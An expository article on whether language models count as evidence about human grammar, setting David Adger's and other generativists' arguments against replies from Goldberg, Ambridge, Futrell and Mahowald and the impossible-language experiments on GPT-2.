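# Replies to David Adger and other generative linguists from researchers who see language models as evidence about grammar

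## What Adger and other generativists claim about grammar and machines

Generative linguistics, which Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, explains language by a mental system of rules that generates the structures of sentences. Generativists hold that people are born with some capacity specific to language, and they call whatever belongs to it universal grammar. Usage-based linguists think children don't need such a capacity and learn grammar from the language around them, using general abilities such as categorising and finding patterns. Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next or a missing word in text. The large ones now write grammatical prose in many languages, although nobody programmed a grammar into them. The two camps disagree about whether this is evidence about how people acquire grammar.

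David Adger, a syntactician at Queen Mary University of London, presented the generative view to general readers in his book *Language Unlimited* (2019). Many replies from usage-based and computational linguists address Chomsky or generativists in general, without naming Adger.

### Prediction, perplexity and minimal pairs

Training starts with a network whose parameters, its internal numbers, have random values. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. It repeats these steps over the whole training text. In practice the units are often pieces of words. All large language models are in this sense probability distributions over strings, as Kesting puts it, and "large" refers to the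 huge amount of training data.

In *Language and Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded talk from Serious Science, Adger explains the principle with the words "the cat sat on the". Most people would continue with "mat". "Cloud" is less usual, and "independence" much less so. "The cat sat on the the" hardly ever occurs, though one can imagine a cat sitting on the word "the" in a big book.

Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has N words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each word in turn, given the words before it, then

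perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose that after "the cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 1/8, "on" 1/2, "the" 1/2 and "mat" 1/8. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word is instead a second "the", with a probability of 1/2048, the perplexity rises to 16. A lower score is better, but the score depends on the text as well as the model, so comparisons between languages need care.

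Linguists have a simpler tool, the minimal pair, which is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* that slight changes can strongly and reliably alter a sentence's structure, interpretation and grammaticality, and that a language has endlessly many such pairs. One of Adger's examples is "The foxes in my greenhouse are jumping around", which becomes ungrammatical if "is" replaces "are". To test a language model, an experimenter compares the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences and marks it correct if the grammatical one scores higher. Because only the verb differs, topic and length cannot explain the result. The noun nearest the verb is the singular "greenhouse", so a model relying on neighbouring words would choose "is". Guessing gets half of all pairs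 right, so experimenters use many of them.

### Adger's case

Trotzke (2021), reviewing Adger's book *Language Unlimited* for the journal *Language*, writes that it starts from the claim that language imposes structure on our experience, so nobody could learn it from experience and pattern-finding alone. Adger says the learner also needs a "sense of structure", which is more or less Chomsky's universal grammar.

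The structure is hierarchical, and the operation that builds it is Merge, which Chomsky proposed in the early 1990s. In Nautilus' *This Simple Structure Unites All Human Languages*, an article adapted from the book, Adger illustrates Merge with "I drink wine". Merge takes two units, "drink" and "wine", and makes a larger unit containing both. The two words have no order until speakers pronounce them, so English has "drink wine" where Japanese has the equivalent of "wine drink". Merge can then apply to its own output, combining the new unit with "I". Malagasy puts the subject last, and Hixkaryana, an Amazonian language, reverses the English order completely, yet on Adger's analysis the grouping is the same in all four languages. In *Mereological Syntax*, a post about a later book, Adger proposes replacing Merge with an operation called Subjoin, which makes one unit a part of another, but he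 keeps the hierarchy.

The usual generative argument that children bring some of this with them is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know things about grammar that their input is too thin to teach. English questions are the classic case. Speakers turn "The man who is singing is tall" into "Is the man who is singing tall?" and never into "Is the man who singing is tall?" A rule that moved the first "is" in the string would give the second, wrong result. The correct rule has to find the "is" of the main clause, so it refers to structure. On *Generativism 1*, an episode of the podcast Because Language, Adger was cautious about this example, though he had another that he liked. He said that many people had tried to derive the question pattern from abilities that are not specific to language, and that he did not know how to evaluate the attempts, but maybe some of them worked.

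One of Adger's examples uses possessives. "Arnie's sister" is a noun phrase, so it can be a possessor too, which gives "Arnie's sister's neighbor" and then "Arnie's sister's neighbor's friend". Each step combines the previous result with one more noun. In his book, Adger extends the series to "Arnie's sister's neighbor's friend's cat's tail's tip's color's brightness". Children hear nothing like that. Adger reports that the linguist Avery Andrews searched a database of recorded speech to English-speaking children and found many single possessors, a small number of doubles and perhaps a few triples, all of the type "John's baby's mother's name".

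A learner who generalised only from this experience might well conclude that English stops at two possessors. A child could grasp that limit, because infants can tell groups of two from groups of three without counting, an ability called subitising. Adger has invented a language with this rule, in which "loik ga tehili ga huna" means "the cat's kitten's tail" and a third "ga" is ungrammatical. Linguists know of no real language like it. A few reportedly permit only one possessor (some have said this of standard German), and the others seem to have no limit. Adger infers that the mind has a structure, prior to experience, that keeps specific numbers out of grammatical rules. When he put the puzzle to Adele Goldberg, a critic of the generative approach, she answered that the restriction comes from the semantics. Adger replied on the podcast that the meaning can be quite flat (there is a cat,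 David has it, there is a tail, the cat has it) and gives no reason to expect one phrase inside another.

Trotzke thinks the long possessive is poor evidence. He writes that some forty years of psycholinguistic research have shown that people do not accept multiple embeddings. Readers from outside linguistics may therefore doubt that the string is "perfectly grammatical", he argues, and linguists from other schools will see it as another case of generativists working with unsubstantiated data. This is a fair objection to the claim that grammar has no upper limit, which rests on strings that nobody says. It is weaker against the argument about counting, which needs only phrases like "David's friend's cat's tail", with three possessors, that few speakers would reject. The effect Trotzke cites arises with clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, and these are much harder to follow than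 a row of possessives.

Homesign is another part of the case. Some deaf children with hearing parents receive no sign language and create a language of their own. If structure came only from the input, it is hard to see where these children would get it.

Adger also argues from experiments with patterns that occur in no language. Iga Nowak and Giosuè Baggio taught children and adults invented languages in which short, frequent words, the counterparts of "the" and "of", either had fixed positions in the sentence or moved more freely, as in real languages. The children learned only the languages with freer positions. The adults learned the fixed-position languages well, perhaps by counting. In another study, from Juan Toro's group in Barcelona, 11-month-old babies learned a rule about repeated vowels ("dabale", "litino") but not the same rule applied to consonants ("dadeno", "bobine"). Rats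 learned both. Adger concludes that rats look for patterns of any sort, while human infants have limits that shape the languages we find. By that standard, a learner that picks up patterns children miss may be a poor model of a child. However, the results do not show that these limits are specific to language, and Adger says only that Nowak and Baggio's findings are "consistent with" a specialised system.

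### How much is built in, and what machines lack

The universal grammar that Adger defends is small. In Nautilus' *Talking Is Throwing Fictional Worlds at One Another*, a 2019 interview, he described his position as "fairly empty but there's still some stuff in there". He avoids the word "innate" because everyone agrees that people are not blank slates, and the question is which inborn abilities serve only language. As an example, he said that many languages mark on the verb how good the speaker's evidence is, but no known language marks whether a situation is dangerous, though that might be useful. On the podcast, he compared universal grammar to an envelope that limits what languages can be like, while use and social life shape what happens inside it.

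In a blog post on whether generativists are giving up innateness, Adger rejects the idea that children learn syntax with the whole of their general intelligence, as they would any complex skill. But he treats the source of any particular feature of grammar as an open question. It could come from a capacity unique to language, a more general one also used for language, or a law of nature, and he regards current theoretical terms as placeholders. This puts him closer to the usage-based side than the slogans suggest. It also makes his position harder to refute, because an opponent who explains one feature by general learning hasn't shown that general learning explains them all.

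In chapter 8 of the book, Adger argues that assistants such as Amazon's Alexa do not learn language by the principles that guide people. Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the book called this a very "un-human" way of understanding. In his talk for Serious Science, Adger explains that an assistant of that period, when asked to play Rachmaninoff, picked the most likely meaning from the keywords, with little regard to how they fitted together. Newer networks kept a memory of earlier words and could get the verb right in the sentence about the foxes. As evidence that they still worked differently from people, Adger cited the linguist Tal Linzen, who gave networks and humans the same tasks and found that they made different mistakes. This is the right kind of evidence, since similar errors would suggest similar processing, but it applies only to the networks Linzen tested. Adger's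 published case predates ChatGPT and the models that followed it.

### Three objections to language models

Other generativists' most familiar complaint about the newer systems is how much data they are trained on. Kodner, Payne and Heinz write in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than large models receive, and they consider this ability of young children the central mystery of language learning. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) make the same contrast more rudely in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for the *New York Times*. Oceanit (2023), the company where Watumull works, quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that gorges on hundreds of terabytes of data. The objection is strong against the largest models, but it would not apply to a model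 that learned the grammar from as many words as a child hears.

Generativists also appeal to impossible languages, invented ones whose rules no human language is known or thought to follow. In the 2025 preprint *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues say that the human language system readily distinguishes these from real languages. They argue that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, such as the faulty question rule that moves the first "is", whereas detecting linear regularities is the whole point of a language model. Similarly, Adger wrote in 2019 that systems based on deep learning treat words as sequences and not as hierarchies. His claim is about how the machines represent sentences. It is a further claim that they learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and experimenters have since tested it.

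This objection is connected to the one about data. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A learner with a weak bias has more candidates to eliminate, so it needs more text, and it can also end up with rules that a child would never consider. If generativists are right, language models need so much data and fail to favour possible rules over impossible ones because their inductive bias is too weak.

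The remaining charge is that language models explain nothing. It goes back to Chomsky's dispute with the linguists of the 1950s. Adger told Because Language that those linguists hoped for a procedure that would derive a grammar from recorded speech. Chomsky objected that no science obtains its theories that way; a linguist has to propose a finite system that generates an unlimited set of sentences and see whether it accounts for the data. From this point of view, a trained language model looks much like the old procedure. Chomsky and colleagues add that people are limited in the explanations they can rationally conjecture, while a machine-learning system can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. Applied to grammar, the argument is that a system that learns a two-possessor limit as easily as the rules languages do have cannot explain why no language has such a limit. The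 argument would therefore weaken if models turned out to have more trouble learning impossible languages than possible ones.

In their *New York Times* essay, Chomsky and colleagues go well beyond Adger. They accuse ChatGPT and similar systems of "amorality, faux science and linguistic incompetence" and say such systems are inherently unable to balance creativity with constraint. Adger's published case contains no moral complaint, and in the talk he granted that machines could become as good at language as people, or better, though in quite a different way. Fluent output counts against the charge of linguistic incompetence. It does not undermine Adger's claim that machines handle language differently, but performance alone cannot support that claim either. The evidence has to come from which languages the models learn easily and how much text they need.

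## The case that language models count as evidence about human grammar

Adger and Adele Goldberg, a linguist at Princeton University, argued about universal grammar in the journal *Mind and Language* in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT appeared. Goldberg works in construction grammar, a usage-based approach that describes a language as a network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. In *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical* (2013), the constructions she described ranged from single words and idioms to "the Xer the Yer" and the ditransitive pattern of "she gave him a book". Adger published a comment on this article that, by Goldberg's account, defended universal grammar and had little to do with her main topic.

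### Goldberg's reply to Adger

Adger had asked why linguists should prefer to explain language by categorisation, social cognition and statistical learning rather than by inborn principles of syntax. Goldberg (2013), in *Explanation and Constructions*, answered that people need these general abilities anyway, so explanations that rely on them cover more facts with fewer assumptions. She argued that the abilities are also useful enough to have evolved, whereas purely syntactic principles are harder to account for, since forming a question incorrectly doesn't threaten people's survival or make them less attractive. Goldberg allowed that such principles might be by-products of something useful, but said that nobody had worked this out. She added that if all languages were the same underneath, the surface variation that children face would be "an unexplained and cruel twist of fate".

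The features that languages share then need another explanation. Goldberg borrowed an example from the psychologist Liz Bates, that people everywhere eat with their hands and not their feet because hands work better, which requires no inborn rule against feet. Similarly, languages tend to put whoever acts and whoever undergoes the action in prominent positions, such as subject and object. Goldberg attributed this to attention. In experiments, viewers looked mainly at the agent of an event, and six-month-old infants attended more to changes of state than to changes of motion alone.

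According to Goldberg, Adger suggested that a faculty of language need not contain anything specific to language. On this view, if children only ever use some of the general abilities that could in principle be used to analyse speech, that restriction is evidence of a language faculty. Goldberg doubted that an ability such as sorting colours could lead to grammatical categories. She also argued that a universal grammar containing only recursion, the ability to apply an operation to its own output, could hardly solve the poverty of the stimulus. This is a difficulty for Adger too, because the less he puts into universal grammar, the more of a child's knowledge has to come from general learning.

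But in 2013 Goldberg could not point to a system that had learned a whole language by general means. Even researchers who were optimistic about statistical learning expected little of neural networks. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) quote Nick Chater and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that neural network simulations typically used small artificial languages and often scaled poorly.

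### How ChatGPT changed Goldberg's mind

In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, Goldberg admits she had privately doubted whether models trained only on text would ever pass for human. ChatGPT changed her mind, and she now sees close parallels between these models and construction grammar.

One of Goldberg's examples is "hazard a guess". The phrase occurs only 187 times in a billion-word corpus of American English, but "a guess" follows the verb "hazard" about half the time. She asked 20 adults to complete "I can't try to hazard", and roughly half supplied "a guess". So people store very specific facts about words. They also say "hazard a wild guess", so the phrase isn't frozen. A network that learns to predict the next word can pick up both facts. It learns a fixed expression when the next word is nearly certain and an open slot when many words could follow,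 and the words that occur in that slot show what may fill it.

In March 2023 Goldberg tried some odd sentences on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It correctly explained "she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", although "sneeze" normally takes no object, and it made sense of "3 computers ago". Goldberg thinks GPT-4's training text probably didn't spell out these meanings. That is doubtful for the first sentence, because construction grammarians have explained such sentences in print since the 1990s. GPT-4 failed on a variant of the old riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be the injured boy's mother. The prompt stated that the surgeon was the boy's adoptive father, but GPT-4 still answered "adopted mother". Two of Goldberg's colleagues made the same mistake. These results don't show what current models can do.

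Goldberg concedes the generativists' point about the amount of training data, and adds that no human could learn a language just by listening to the radio. People also draw on the situation, and they are good at guessing what others intend. She attributes much of ChatGPT's success to extra training based on people's rankings of answers for helpfulness, which she compares to human cooperativeness. That extra training complicates the argument about grammar, because children get nothing like it.

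### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Researchers who cite language models against generative linguistics differ widely in how strong their claims are. Some say that the models refute Chomsky's approach. Others say only that the models are an existence proof that grammar can be learned without built-in rules. Futrell and Mahowald treat them as model systems, which scientists study to learn about something else, as biologists study fruit flies.

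The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi made the boldest claim in the title of a 2023 paper, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. As Futrell and Mahowald describe this view, linguists' theories were useless for building the only machines that use language as people do, so the theory of language should start again from large neural networks.

The best argument that language models count as evidence about human grammar is generativists' record of predicting what statistical models could not learn. In 1957 Chomsky wrote that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, because neither had occurred before. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues, Chomsky among them, still argued that statistical approaches could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the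 ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in structure. Neural networks have since learned agreement, embedded clauses and many dependencies between a question word and a distant gap.

A learner's inductive bias can be a soft preference for simple rules rather than a hard restriction to a narrow range of candidate grammars. Linguists usually thought the restriction was needed to prevent overfitting, in which a learner memorises its data or finds a freakish rule that fits them but fails on new sentences. When engineers enlarged their networks, error on new data first fell and then rose, as this view predicted. But when they went past the size at which a network could memorise everything, the error fell again, a pattern known as double descent. This is probably because training steers large networks towards simple rules, even though they can represent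 freakish ones.

This undermines the argument that language would be unlearnable without a tightly restrictive universal grammar, but it doesn't show that children have no such restrictions. Futrell and Mahowald call hard restrictions a viable hypothesis that has lost its elegance, which seems fairer than calling it refuted.

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to Piantadosi in 2023 that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. With Danny Fox, he has also objected that the models have no competence, the generativists' term for knowledge of a language as distinct from its use. On this account, people make agreement errors even though their underlying knowledge has no errors, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists never observe competence in people either, but infer it from judgments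 and behaviour, and could do the same with a network. One could also distinguish the information in a network's internal states from how well a later step extracts it.

A model's raw probabilities are not the same as grammaticality. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical sentence 64 times as likely, because its words are more common. Using minimal pairs largely solves this measurement problem. The difference between probability and grammaticality is a stronger objection to calling the model a theory of grammar, because a generative grammar specifies which strings are grammatical, while an experimenter has to work out what a language model has learned about them.

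### Ambridge and the existence proof

Ben Ambridge, who studies child language at the University of Manchester, proposed a "radical exemplar model" in the journal *First Language* in 2020. In this model, speakers store the utterances they hear and produce new ones by analogy, without stored abstractions such as "verb". Adger replied with a short commentary, *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalization*. Ambridge called his response "You're all right and I've changed my mind". By then he had begun to think that a large language model was a working example of what he had only sketched.

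In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ambridge recalls a challenge that Steven Pinker set in 1979. A learner who relies on which words occur in the same places might hear "they must fish", "they eat fish" and "they eat rabbits", and conclude that "they must rabbits" is English. Critics demanded a system that learned grammar by analogy without making such errors. Ambridge, who would uninvent language models if he could, says they are that system. He argues that their need for huge amounts of data and their lack of real-world grounding don't matter when the aim is to show that such a system can exist.

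The detailed evidence concerns verbs. English speakers say both "the ball rolled" and "someone rolled the ball". They also say "the man laughed", but instead of "someone laughed the man" they have to say "someone made the man laugh". In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) compare several explanations for this difference. One, taken from Adger's 2003 textbook *Core Syntax*, is that each verb has features that determine what it can combine with. This analysis gets the broad facts right but doesn't predict how bad a particular sentence will sound.

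Goldberg's account, statistical preemption, does better. If a child keeps hearing "made him laugh" in situations where "laughed him" would have served, the child concludes that "laughed him" is wrong. A simple measure is

preemption = N(made Y laugh) / (N(made Y laugh) + N(laughed Y))

where N is the number of times each pattern occurs. With 95 cases of the first and 5 of the second the value is 0.95, and the closer it comes to 1, the worse "laughed him" should sound. The trouble lies in the counting. "She laughed him out of town" has an object, but it is unclear whether it should count, and the same goes for the many senses of "drop" in "drop the ball", "drop the price" and "drop a hint".

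Ambridge and Blything avoided these decisions by using a model's ratings. They chose text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that had some training in following instructions but none from human rankings. After a practice session, it rated pairs such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" on a five-point scale. For each verb, the researchers subtracted one rating from the other, which cancels any general tendency to rate sentences with rare words lower. They compared the differences with those from 48 students at the University of Liverpool. The correlation was 0.92, so the model's preferences account for about 85% of the variation between verbs in the students' preferences. For the raw ratings, the correlation was 0.90 for sentences like "Someone barked the dog" and 0.84 for the versions with "made".

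They then invented three verbs, meaning to laugh, fall or disappear in a particular way. OpenAI had withdrawn the first model by then, so they used a less capable one, davinci-002. It favoured the "made" version by about 75 to 25 for all three, which suggests that it was not just relying on familiar verbs. But they tested only three verbs, in what they call an informal test, and the definitions linked each new verb to a familiar one.

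Futrell and Mahowald advise against asking models directly whether sentences are grammatical, since a model may have the knowledge without being able to report it. A failure on such a test is therefore hard to interpret, but a success on this scale shows that text contains enough information to recover fine differences between verbs, and that a general learner can find it. How much text a learner needs is a separate question, and Ambridge and Blything accept that their model had far more than a child does.

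### Can a model be a theory?

Ambridge and Blything argue that "the model is the theory". They say a theory should explain known facts and make testable predictions about new ones, and that on verbs the model does both better than its rivals. Some critics complain that nobody knows what the model is doing. Ambridge and Blything reply that thousands of lines of code specify it completely. They concede that people lack an intuitive description of it, but they agree with Piantadosi that a scientific theory doesn't have to come with one. A reviewer objected that English speakers also give reliable judgments, yet nobody calls a speaker a theory. Ambridge and Blything answer that engineers chose the model's architecture and learning method, and that those choices amount to a theory of how language is acquired.

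This answer works better for learning than for grammar. The code specifies how the network adjusts itself, but what the network has learned about "laugh" or "roll" is in billions of numerical parameters that the engineers did not choose and cannot interpret. Ambridge and Blything summarise the model as storing utterances in some form and abstracting across them, which is no more precise than the verbal theories they criticise.

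Futrell and Mahowald argue that prediction does not make linguistic concepts redundant, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens who knew all of physics could predict that a certain clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss the simpler explanation that a person wanted coffee. Someone who explained verb agreement by listing a network's parameters, without the concept of a subject, would also miss a simpler explanation. Futrell and Mahowald call such concepts "real patterns", whether or not anyone is born with them. They also quote Adger, who wrote in 2022 that generative grammarians regard the things they posit much as physicists regard quarks, as the best explanation available, without knowing exactly what those things correspond to. Futrell and Mahowald hold a similar view, and hope that studying the insides of language models will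 help to find out what the concepts correspond to.

### Language models as model systems

Neuroscientists already use networks in this way. Engineers built artificial vision systems to recognise objects, and the layers of those systems turned out to resemble successive stages of visual processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald explain this by the "contravariance principle": the more constrained a problem is, the fewer solutions it has, so different systems that solve it are likely to converge. They argue that language is a heavily constrained problem. This is a reason to look for similarities between language models and humans, but each similarity still needs its own evidence.

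Their most telling example is an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". It therefore fitted both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. On new sentences where the rules conflict, the networks tended to follow the subject rule. This is the same kind of problem as the question rule in the poverty of the stimulus argument. The networks solved it as people do without any built-in syntax, although the rest of the text may have given them clues about structure.

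Futrell and Mahowald also think that the models support the view that grammatical categories have fuzzy edges. Researchers found that one network, BERT, represented the subjects of passive sentences as less typical than those of active sentences with an object. Functional linguists have long described subjects in this graded way, but had trouble turning the idea into a system that could process a sentence. Futrell and Mahowald think language models prove that such theories can work.

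Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, whose commentary on this article appeared as a preprint in 2026, call the models "useless for linguistics". Some of their reasons are weak. For example, they contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts of a data centre in Memphis, but this compares hardware. Their point about development is better. Children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not, and Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing similar in language models. Futrell and Mahowald accept that children and models develop differently, but say that a trained model can still show how a brain might represent grammar. This is a reasonable defence of using models to study adult knowledge, but it does little to support using them as models of how children learn.

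Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci, computational linguists at the University of Pisa, raise a different problem. They argue that language consists in relating forms to meanings, and that language models only produce plausible forms. Aeroplanes, by contrast, taught physicists about flight because they really fly. The objection matters more for constructions, which usage-based linguists define as pairs of form and function, than for agreement, which can be tested on form alone.

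### Icelandic, and doubts among usage-based linguists

Most of the evidence comes from English. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bjarki Ármannsson, Iris Edda Nowenstein and Einar Freyr Sigurðsson report a test of gender agreement inside Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best language model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. These were leading models of 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But the researchers estimate that children master the pattern from at most 20 million words, while the largest online corpus of Icelandic has about 2.6 billion words and, as far as they could find, no counterexamples to the pattern. If the models were trained on most of that text, newer models that succeed after training on even more would still not be learning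 the way Icelandic children do.

Some usage-based linguists don't want the support that language models seem to offer. Bastian Bunzeck, Sina Zarrieß, Stefan Hartmann and Elena Lieven agree that the models show how much recurrent patterns matter, but they say that Futrell and Mahowald reduce usage-based linguistics to statistics. In their view, using language means acting in a social world, and children learn what forms mean by working out what other people intend.

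They cite a 2019 study of Finnish and Polish children in which this made a measurable difference. Adults use "you" forms of verbs very often when talking to children, and a computational model that learned from such speech mastered them well before the "I" forms. The children produced the "I" forms earlier and more accurately, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves. The result shows that frequency alone can predict the wrong order, but the model was not a large language model, so we don't know what one would do with the same input. Several groups have begun to train small language models to communicate successfully as well as to predict text, but according to Bunzeck and colleagues, most of these experiments have lowered the models' scores on grammar tests.

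## Can language models tell possible languages from impossible ones?

No known language has a rule that reverses the words of a sentence or marks a verb's number exactly four words after the verb. Chomsky and colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the models lack whatever keeps such rules out of human languages.

If models learn impossible languages less well than possible ones, some human-like preferences can arise in a learner without a built-in grammar. This would weaken the argument that some kinds of language don't exist because people are born with a universal grammar, though it would not disprove universal grammar. Some kinds of language may also not exist for reasons unrelated to learning, such as historical accident, so models may learn some of them easily.

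### Twelve altered versions of English

Chomsky and colleagues cited a single experiment, from *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* by Mitchell and Bowers (2020). Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory, on unnatural versions of English. In one version, for example, part of each sentence was reversed. The networks learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects with high accuracy. The same internal connections handled much of both the natural and the unnatural structures, which Mitchell and Bowers took as a sign that the networks' knowledge was not human-like. But they tested only one feature of grammar, and engineers have since replaced recurrent networks with transformers, the design behind GPT.

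In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 117 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on twelve altered versions of English and three controls, five times each with different random starting values. All fifteen versions were made from the BabyLM text, about 100 million words meant to approximate what a child hears. They then measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way.

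One of their sentences is "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 divides text into units called tokens, and it splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

| Version | The sentence |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Local shuffle, groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Full reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Control for word hop | He clean S his very messy bookshelf . |
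| Word hop | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The local shuffle puts each group of three tokens in the order third, first, second. In word hop, the verb loses its ending and a marker appears four words later, S for singular or P for plural. The control has the same markers directly after the verb. (The reversed sentences and their controls also had a marker at a random position, which the table omits.)

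Other versions used larger groups, put every second token first, reversed only part of the sentence, or placed the marker four tokens after the verb. The most drastic ones shuffled whole sentences. Three of these applied the same new order to all sentences of the same length, and another used a random order every time.

GPT-2 did worse on every altered version than on its control. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the shuffles based on sentence length and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Reversal and the hopping markers made little difference to overall perplexity. Kallini and colleagues plotted these results as curves, but *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity values from its own GPT-2 runs on most of the same alterations. Perplexity was 23.2 for English, 36.8 for a length-based shuffle and 42.7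 for the random shuffle. Full reversal raised it only from 21.0 to 21.2.

### The word-hop test and information locality

Overall perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and few of them are verb markers. Kallini and colleagues therefore tested the markers separately, using surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to a word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. The markers were least surprising to the control model throughout training. The researchers also deleted the marker and compared its surprisal with that of the word that then came in its place. After "He clean", a model that expects S should find "his" much more surprising. This difference was largest in the control model too. The word-hop model did learn where its markers belonged, only less well. Counting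 tokens was easier than counting words, presumably because tokens are the units GPT-2 works with.

To see how the models predicted the marker, the researchers copied internal states from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, and checked which copies changed the predicted marker. The control and both hopping models worked in the same way, so the counting rule needed no special mechanism. Information about number stayed at the subject for about three layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The control model reached almost perfect scores on this test after about 1,500 of 3,000 training steps, sooner than the models that had to learn the counting rule.

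Kallini and colleagues think the models' preference for English comes from information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to stand close together. When GPT-2 predicts a token, the nearby ones are usually the most useful. People may have a similar preference because they process speech as it arrives. Locality explains why small local shuffles do less harm than large ones, and why full reversal does so little harm, since each word keeps its neighbours. The reversal result is a problem for using locality to explain which languages are possible, because backwards English is generally considered impossible and a preference for locality gives a learner no reason to avoid it.

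### Hunter's missing comparison

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA, argues that the word-hop experiment tests the wrong contrast. In word hop, unlike its control, the marker follows a counting rule and stands at a distance from the verb. Either difference could make word hop harder to learn. Real languages often connect distant words, but, as in the English question rule, the connection depends on constituents, the phrases into which words group, and never on counting. The rest of English grammar, including its phrase-based rules, is the same in both word hop and the control, so it cannot affect the comparison.

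A fairer comparison for word hop would put the marker at the end of the verb's object. This gives "He clean it S with a big red broom", where word hop has "He clean it with a big S red broom". Hunter also suggests keeping the original control and changing the counting rule to count from where "will" would stand. This gives "He always clean his messy S bookshelf", where the control has "He always clean S his messy bookshelf". Neither pair is perfect. The first needs software to find the objects, and linguists disagree about what counts as an object in some cases. In the second, the control's marker always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to phrases.

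Hunter is right that the word-hop result doesn't show a preference for phrases over counting. His proposal would also test the locality explanation. If only distance matters, a marker placed after a long object should be about as hard to learn as one placed by counting, at the same distance from the verb. If the marker placed after the object is easier to learn, the model has a preference much closer to the one generativists attribute to people.

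Kallini and colleagues also did not test Adger's own example, the limit of two possessors. Researchers could train a model on speech to children, removing the rare triple possessors so that the data fit both a grammar with the limit and one without it. They could then test whether the model accepts "David's friend's cat's tail", which has three possessors.

### What happens in other languages

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended the shuffling and reversal experiments to twelve languages but left out the counting rules. The training data were translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in the English version, and GPT-2 small was trained three times on each language. Eleven languages had lower perplexity than all their altered versions at every stage of training. In Italian, the version with neighbouring tokens swapped had slightly lower perplexity than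 the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the differences in French, Italian and Portuguese faded during training.

The result is different when all the languages are compared with each other. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. If higher perplexity meant that a language was less natural, Turkish would be less natural than this shuffled English, yet millions of children learn Turkish without difficulty. A program that classified languages as real or impossible by perplexity alone scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

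Perplexity depends on the language as well as the model. Languages differ in how much they pack into a word and how freely they order words, so even a perfect learner would have different perplexities for Turkish and English. Comparing a language with an altered version of itself avoids most of these differences, but not all. When Yang and colleagues imposed a single fixed order on the words in noun phrases, perplexity fell below that of the real language, even for orders that no known language uses. They suggest this is because the alteration removed exceptions found in real languages, such as "a beautiful five days". In a separate test with pairs of sentences, the real languages did better than the two unattested orders.

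Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, studied rare word orders rather than impossible ones. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, nearly always have prepositions. The researchers made a version of English with "the house in" instead of "in the house", and four others that broke similar tendencies. They did the same with Japanese. After training on 100 million words, two kinds of model had nearly the same perplexity on the altered and real languages in nine of ten comparisons. But when the models had to choose between the right and wrong word order, those trained on the real languages were more accurate over the course of training in all ten.

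This suggests a preference for common word orders, if the altered texts are reliable. The software that rearranged the sentences often got about a fifth of the changes wrong, and did worse with sentences built around "is" or "was". Xu and colleagues warn that these errors might explain some or all of the effect.

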